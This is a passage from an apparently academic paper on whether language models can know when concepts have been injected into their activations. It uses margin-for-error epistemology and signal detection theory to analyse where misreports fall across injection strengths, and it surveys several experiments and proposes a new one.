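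If a model contradicts itself most often near the detection threshold, that shows the limit of its ability to detect implanted concepts, but not where most of its false answers are. On most questions, a person who hesitates and changes her mind is usually near the limit of what she can judge, and she also makes most of her mistakes there. Detection is different because the answer "no" is true only at strength zero and false at every strength above it.

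Inconsistency need not peak at the threshold either. If a model reports a concept in at most 40% of trials at any strength, the threshold is the strength at which it reports the concept in 20%. Two answers disagree 32% of the time at the threshold and 48% of the time at the strength where the model reports the concept most often. Pooling concepts makes the threshold an even worse guide to inconsistency, since a model that always reports half the concepts and never reports the others has a pooled rate of 50% with no inconsistency.

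The example also relates these quantities only in terms of the internal signal. If the signal grows slowly at first and then quickly as injection strength increases, as it seems to have done in Rivera and Africa's trained models, the range of strengths with nearly certain misses widens and the zone of inconsistency narrows.

### Which correct answers could be knowledge

The margin-for-error principle is more informative about true answers than about misreports. A correct answer falls short of knowledge if the observer would have given it in a similar case where it was false. A model's "yes" and "no" answers differ greatly by this test.

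When the model answers "yes" to an injection right at the threshold, the most similar cases are slightly weaker or stronger injections. The model might answer "no" to some of these, but wherever it answers "yes" it is right. Its even chance of missing the injection doesn't matter, because safety concerns the belief the model formed, not one it might have failed to form. A "yes" is false only when the noise on a control trial exceeds the criterion, which happens three times in a thousand.

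A "no" on a control trial is true, but the model would also answer "no" to 96% of injections with a mean signal of 1. If weak injections count as similar cases, none of the model's "no" answers on control trials amounts to knowledge that there was no injection, even though it is right on practically every control trial. The table shows how often each answer is false when half of the trials are controls and all the injections have the same mean signal.

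| Mean signal of the injections | "Yes" answers that are false | "No" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 44% |
| 2.75 | 0.6% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 10% |

When injections are very weak, a "no" is barely more informative than a coin toss about whether a concept was implanted. The model rarely answers "yes" at these strengths, but when it does, it is still usually right.

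A low rate of false alarms does not guarantee that a "yes" is safe. Williamson holds that no probability short of 1 turns a true belief into knowledge, and that someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery does not know that it will lose. Safety depends on whether the false alarms happen in cases similar to the one at hand. If they come from a few odd prompts, like the trial number that made Gemma-3-27B report apples, then a "yes" on an ordinary trial may be safe. If they can occur at random on any trial, a strict reader of the margin-for-error principle could deny that the model ever knows a concept was implanted.

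Second, Srinivasan's requirement about confidence is harder to meet because, if confidence rises with the signal, it also counts control trials where the signal fell just short of the criterion. In the example, counting every signal above 2.5 raises the share of troublesome controls from 0.3% to 0.6%. The "yes" is slightly less secure by this standard, but the contrast with "no" remains.

How we judge a "no" depends on which injections count as similar, and the principle gives little guidance on that. Williamson accepts that it may be impossible to specify the similar cases without already relying on judgments about knowledge. If a laboratory injects only at full strength, one could argue that weak injections are too remote to matter, and a "no" would then be about as good as it looks judging by the last row of the table. But in a sweep that begins close to zero, weak injections are among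 the trials the model actually faces.

A model that answers "no" could still know that there was no strong injection, without knowing that there was no injection at all. Williamson describes a Mr Magoo, who looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. For all he knows, it is 665 or 667 inches tall, but he does know that it is not 60 or 6,000. Similarly, a model would answer "no" in only 0.3% of trials with an injection whose mean signal is 5.5. When it answers "no", it is therefore in about as good a position to rule out an injection of that size as it is to affirm one when it answers "yes".

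A model's "no" can be reasonable even if the model doesn't know that it is true. Berker stresses that safety is a requirement on knowledge, not on justified belief, since people can be justified in believing things that are false. A model might be justified in denying an injection, whether or not one took place, if its signal is faint and it has good reason to think that faint signals are usually noise.

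### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Williamson uses the example of Mr Magoo to show that someone can know something without knowing that they know it. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) gives a simpler model with three positions in a row, in which an observer can never rule out a position next to their own. For concept injection, the positions could be strong injection, weak injection and no injection.

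At the strong position, the model can rule out "none", so it knows that there was an injection. But it cannot rule out that it is at the weak position, where it would not know this because it could not rule out "none". So at the strong position, it does not know that it knows. If the three positions start out equally likely, then at the strong position the probability that it knows, given its evidence, is only one half. Williamson makes this probability as low as he likes by adding more weak positions. With one strong position and 99 weak ones that the model cannot tell apart from it, the probability is 1 in 100.

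A follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" separately tests whether the model knows that it detected an injection, and this knowledge has its own margin for error. A model might correctly report an injection, know that it happened, and still have good reason to doubt that it had detected anything.

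## Where the misreports fall

Most of the false reports in published injection experiments are denials of weak injections, and these denials become rarer as the injection approaches the detection threshold. We would expect this pattern from an observer with a strict criterion, but not if errors simply gathered around the threshold. No study seems to have tested the margin-for-error prediction directly on reports of injected concepts, so the evidence has to come from experiments with other purposes. The most useful ones test reports about a boundary within the range of strengths, such as the one between weak and moderate injections.

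### Errors from zero strength to derailment

The misreports may come from a limited ability to tell similar cases apart (which margin-for-error principles rely on), a strict criterion for reporting a detection, differences between concepts, or damage to the process that produces the report. None of these explanations covers every kind of error.

| Error | Where it occurs | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
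| False alarm | Zero strength | Chance and odd prompts; a strict criterion keeps it rare |
| Miss, very weak injection | Just above zero | Limited discrimination |
| Miss, weak injection | Below the threshold | Strict criterion |
| Miss at the best setting | Near the peak | Differences between concepts |
| Wrong name | Wherever the model reports injections | Little information about the concept |
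| Wrong source | From the best setting upward | Resemblance to seeing, and damage |
| Garbled answer | Far above the threshold | Damage |

False alarms are too rare to show much of a pattern, so the comparison depends mostly on misses. Many of Gemma-3-27B's misses at raw strength 2 seem to come from a strict criterion for reporting a concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. If the true false-alarm rate beforehand was 0.3%, as in the vision-language experiments, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.5 to 1.8, while the criterion c fell from 2.0 to 0.55. The more lenient criterion alone would have raised the detection rate to about 52%, so it accounts for most of the gain. These figures are rough because they pool concepts with very different detection rates.

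Even weaker injections may leave the model with nothing to report. Gemma 2 9B missed every injection at strength 0.5, despite having been trained to report them.

At Gemma's best setting, misses depend more on which concept was injected. The 258 concepts in the failure group produced about three quarters of the misses, but would have produced about half if all concepts had been equally detectable. Few of these misses are borderline, since Gemma detected the failure concepts in only 8.8% of trials on average. Strength 4 is near the threshold of the pooled curve but well below the threshold of many individual concepts.

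Most of Qwen3-235B's wrong guesses in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* were "apple", which does not fit the idea of confusion between similar cases. Asking about thoughts can also make naming harder. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the exact word in 3.3% of trials when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked about an injected thought, and in 8.7% when they injected the concept without asking about thoughts. These errors occur at strengths where detection works well, so they are not limited to the highest strengths.

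Errors about the source fit better if "similar" means similar to seeing something. Vectors made from pictures and injected at the image's own tokens probably resemble normal perception most closely, and they produced the most source errors. With ordinary concept vectors, these errors became more common as injection strength rose. A strong injection may also push the concept into the first field the model fills in, which in the standard prompt is the field for what it sees.

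### Where repeated answers disagree

If a model's detection rate peaks at 20%, its answers are least consistent at the injection strength where that peak occurs, because two answers differ more often the closer the detection rate is to 50%.

| Point on the curve | Detection rate | Two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the peak | 5% | 9.5% |
| The threshold, half of the peak | 10% | 18% |
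| The peak | 20% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of Lindsey's trials at strengths 2 and 4, so by this measure its answers should have been less consistent there than at its threshold. The 32% disagreement rate is an upper limit because it pools the concepts. If Opus always reported the same ten of the 50 concepts, repeated answers about any one concept would never disagree.

Two answers from Gemma about the same concept can disagree at most about 38% of the time. The figure would be 47% if Gemma detected every concept at its pooled rate of 38.2%, but it never detected some concepts and nearly always detected others.

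Garbled answers move the peak further from the threshold. If 60% of the answers at some high strength are garbled, 20% are "yes" and 20% are "no", two answers fall into different categories 56% of the time. Most of that disagreement doesn't come from uncertainty about whether there was an injection.

### Rating the strength of an injection

When a model is asked how strong an injection was, the correct answer changes at certain points along the strength scale, and the model cannot answer by simply denying the injection. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B this kind of question in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, the first version of *Detecting the Disturbance*. They told the model that they had injected a thought and asked it to rate the strength as weak (1 to 5), moderate (5 to 10), strong (10 to 15) or very strong (15 or more).

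Each concept vector was scaled to length 1 and multiplied by 4, 9 or 16. These three strengths, combined with ten concepts, four layers, two kinds of vector and two choices of which tokens to cover, gave 480 trials. A grading model marked an answer correct only if it was coherent and gave the right rating, so garbled answers counted as wrong.

The paper's headline result is an accuracy of up to 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. The 70% comes from injections at layer 18 with a coefficient of 9, where the right answer was always "moderate". A model that preferred the word "moderate" would do equally well there without any information about the strength. This setting had at most 20 trials and was the most accurate of 24 settings. Over all settings, the model was right in 18.3% of trials, while answering "moderate" every time would have scored 33%.

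Accuracy on this task rose with the depth of the injection. Hahami and colleagues found this counterintuitive because injecting at a later layer leaves less computation for reading the signal. Accuracy possibly rose because activations usually grow with depth, so the same coefficient disturbs later layers less and garbles fewer answers.

The paper reports only the share of correct answers, so readers cannot tell whether wrong ratings fell next to the right one. The experiment also has no clear cases to compare with borderline ones, because each coefficient is exactly one unit from a boundary (4 from 5, 9 from 10, and 16 from 15). No injection was in the "strong" range.

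Even a full set of confusions between adjacent ratings would not single out margin-for-error principles. Signal detection theory predicts the same thing from noise, and Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives a similar pattern from the cost of information. In his model, an agent chooses between two answers and pays for telling neighboring cases apart. Let t be the strength of a stimulus, π(t) how often it occurs, p(t) the probability of answering "strong", and u(t) the gain from that answer relative to the alternative. The agent chooses the curve p that maximizes

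∫ π(t) [u(t)p(t) − λ p′(t)² / (p(t)(1 − p(t)))] dt

The second term penalizes sudden changes in p, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If all strengths are equally common and the gain from answering "strong" rises with strength, the best curve is S-shaped, unless the agent does best by ignoring the stimulus. The curve changes fastest in the middle, where the better answer switches, and higher stakes make it steeper. An agent that follows this curve makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. This result requires no assumption about what the agent knows.

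Errors can also fall mostly on one side of a boundary. In *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026), people stated how much of an object must have a color before they call it that color, and then judged objects. The thresholds they stated were about twice as high as the ones they applied. If someone states a threshold of 40% but applies one of 20%, most of their violations of the rule involve objects with between 20% and 40% of the color. A model could make a similar mistake with Hahami and colleagues' scale, since nothing in the prompt shows it what a strength of 5 or 10 is like.

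### Numeric ratings of emotional states

Ratings from 0 to 9 leave more room for small errors than four categories do. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked small chat models to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were at each turn of 40 conversations. He had used a linear probe to find a direction for each state, and he compared the ratings with the activations' position along that direction.

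The digits that the models wrote were nearly useless because they kept repeating a few values. Martorell therefore used the average of all ten digits, each weighted by its probability P(i):

expected rating = sum over i from 0 to 9 of i × P(i)

In Llama-3.2-3B, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe's reading from before the question. Steering the model along one of the directions moved the rating the expected way. The probabilities therefore contained graded information about the state even when the written digit stayed the same.

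The paper's current version, *Don't Ask*, is much less favorable. It finds that the rating question shifts the state along the probe's direction, and that the rating mostly follows the state after the question. In six of seven Llama and Gemma models, the rating was on average more closely associated with the probe for some other state than with the probe for the state being rated. Models' ratings of themselves also tracked their ratings of the user (standardized associations of 0.27 to 0.38) almost as well as their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44).

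If a model's rating of one state also depends on other states, researchers can't use it to tell whether errors cluster near a boundary of that state. In an injection experiment, they at least know the strength of the added vector, however the question affects the activations. But a model's report of how happy it is could still be wrong because another state changed the rating, a possibility missing from the usual explanations of misses.

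### An injected pain state at four doses

Increasing the strength doesn't always reduce misses. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) injected a direction that other researchers had linked to pain into three open models, at strengths of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 times the typical length of an activation. He added it while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, he then asked whether anything had changed and offered five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. As a control, he showed the model the same transcript with no vector, because the altered answer might reveal the state.

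In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters never named pain. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B at the highest dose, which named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but in 3 of the same 120 the text alone was enough for it to do so. The miss rate was therefore almost the same at the lowest dose as at one five times higher, and the models never reached a threshold around which errors could cluster.

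At the point where the model began its report, a linear probe told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, so the signal was not too weak. Training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, enabled the models to name the state correctly on every held-out task. A strict criterion for reporting does not explain the missed reports either. Ferrara tested Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter that other researchers had trained to remove its denials of feelings. Under one wording, it reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, including those without an injection, and never named pain. When he offered only two emotions and no "nothing" option, the models' choices still did not move towards pain. The information seems to reach the point where the answer forms but is not connected to the right word. This failure is separate from the four in the comparison above.

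When the vector stayed active during the report, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at a dose of 0.6, but Llama named it in 37.8% at 1.5. The apparent threshold between these doses comes from damage to the reporting process, because the vector affected whatever the model wrote. When the same steered model judged a neutral passage by someone else at 1.5, it found pain there in 38.3% of trials. Between 65% and 100% of the self-reports at this dose also lacked a usable category, so another model had to classify them.

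Ferrara's trained models provide the clearest case of confusion between neighbors. He trained them to report six states and tested them on five others. Qwen called sadness "pain" in every trial and anger "fear" in 70%. Llama made the same two mistakes in 80% and 49% of trials under the same wording. In these four cases, the wrong label belonged to the trained state with the most similar vector. However, Qwen also called music "joy", even though the vector for bread was closer. Limited discrimination predicts confusion between neighbors, but the training had never rewarded the correct labels, so these mistakes are limited evidence for it.

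### Dropout and noise

An injected concept vector can itself lead a model to say the concept's name. Disturbances without any meaning avoid this problem. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations for one sentence and then asked the models about the disturbance. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, and Gaussian noise adds a random number to each one.

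Two separate tests set the range of strengths for each model. The lower limit is the highest strength at which the model could only guess which of two sentences had been disturbed. The upper limit is the highest strength at which it still correctly answered at least 95% of easy questions about the sentences, such as which one was about animals. For dropout in Qwen3-32B, the range ran from 18% to 54% of the activations. Before anyone looks at the model's yes-or-no answers, this procedure identifies the strengths that are too weak to register and those that damage the model.

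When Fornasiere and colleagues showed models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, no model answered yes for more than 12.6% of undisturbed sentences. At the lower limit of disturbance strength, the share was at most 16.2%. At the upper limit, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Misses were most common for the weakest disturbances and fell steadily as strength increased, as expected when any disturbance above zero makes yes the correct answer. The models' limited ability to tell disturbed sentences from undisturbed ones explains the misses at the lower limit well, since the models could not locate those disturbances either.

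Olmo-3.1-32B rarely said yes at any strength, although it could locate the stronger disturbances very accurately. Its misses seem to come from a strict criterion for saying yes. Preference training (DPO) did not make it less sensitive to the disturbances, but it did make it answer "no" more often, even to questions with no correct answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. When one of two sentences was weakly disturbed and Olmo was asked which one, it often answered "neither", which was not an option.

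Telling dropout from noise is a better test of confusion between similar cases. At low strengths, both come close to no disturbance at all, so they should be hardest to tell apart there. Qwen3-32B fits this:

| Strength | Says "dropout" when it was dropout | Says "noise" when it was noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 95.8% | 4.4% |
| Upper limit | 99.0% | 14.5% |

Average accuracy rises only from 50% to 57%, but this understates the change because the model strongly prefers the word "dropout". Sensitivity rises from almost zero to about 1.3. The model had no strong preference between "masking" and "jitter", and when the researchers used those names for the disturbances, it recognized noise in up to 86.7% of trials. Fifty pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", did not produce the same pattern.

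Qwen3.8-27B also became more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger, but most of the other models often became less accurate. A shift in preference could explain these drops. If both disturbances make a model more likely to answer "dropout", its accuracy on noise falls even if it loses no information about which disturbance was applied. Limited discrimination cannot explain the drops, because stronger disturbances should be easier to tell apart.

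### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would trace a separate curve for each concept, in one model and at one layer. Testing 50 concepts at 20 finely spaced strengths, from zero to the point where the model derails, with 100 answers at each strength, would take 100,000 answers and give each rate a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. More control trials are needed because false alarms are so rare. Showing that their true rate is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 trials without a false alarm.

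The model would answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" and state its confidence. Researchers could read the probability of each answer from the logits at the first output token, as in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, and compute confidence as an expected value, as Martorell does for ratings. They would also need full replies from the model, because first-token scoring always produces an answer and would hide derailment.

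Studies should count garbled replies separately at every strength. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) tests steering towards an emotion in models that imitate individual people. The effect on a check question grew steadily with steering strength, but at the highest strength only 72% of the answers about gratitude and 77% of those about lack of control were readable, so the strongest effects came from a selected set of answers. Some of Ferrara's earlier tests had no complete pairs of trials left to compare, because all of a model's answers on a given task were unreadable.

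A second question would provide a boundary inside the scale. The researchers would inject at a reference strength in one sentence and at a different strength in another, then ask the model which injection was stronger. They would repeat this with several reference strengths and add easy questions about the sentences to measure how much the injections impair the model.

| Explanation | Results that would favor it |
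|---|---|
| Limited discrimination | Comparison errors peak where the two strengths are equal, and the peak moves with the reference; "cannot tell" is about as common at zero as for very weak injections |
| Strict criterion | Confidence in "no" falls well before the first "yes"; a more lenient prompt turns many denials into reports and adds few false alarms |
| Differences between concepts | Each concept has a steep curve at its own strength, and the curves nearly coincide once each strength is divided by that concept's threshold |
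| Damage to reporting | Misreports rise at the same strengths as garbled replies and errors on easy questions |

"Cannot tell" answers at zero injection strength would be particularly informative. A model that allowed for its own margin for error would not confidently deny an injection on a control trial, because a very weak injection would have felt the same to it, or at least produced the same signal. A model with only a strict criterion would confidently answer "no" both at zero and just above it.

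"Cannot tell" could also be a habit the model learned in training. Asking about the coin flip under the same injections, with the same three options, would show how often the model gives that answer when it has no information. If it answers "no" even to that question, its denials of weak injections are weak evidence of what it can detect.
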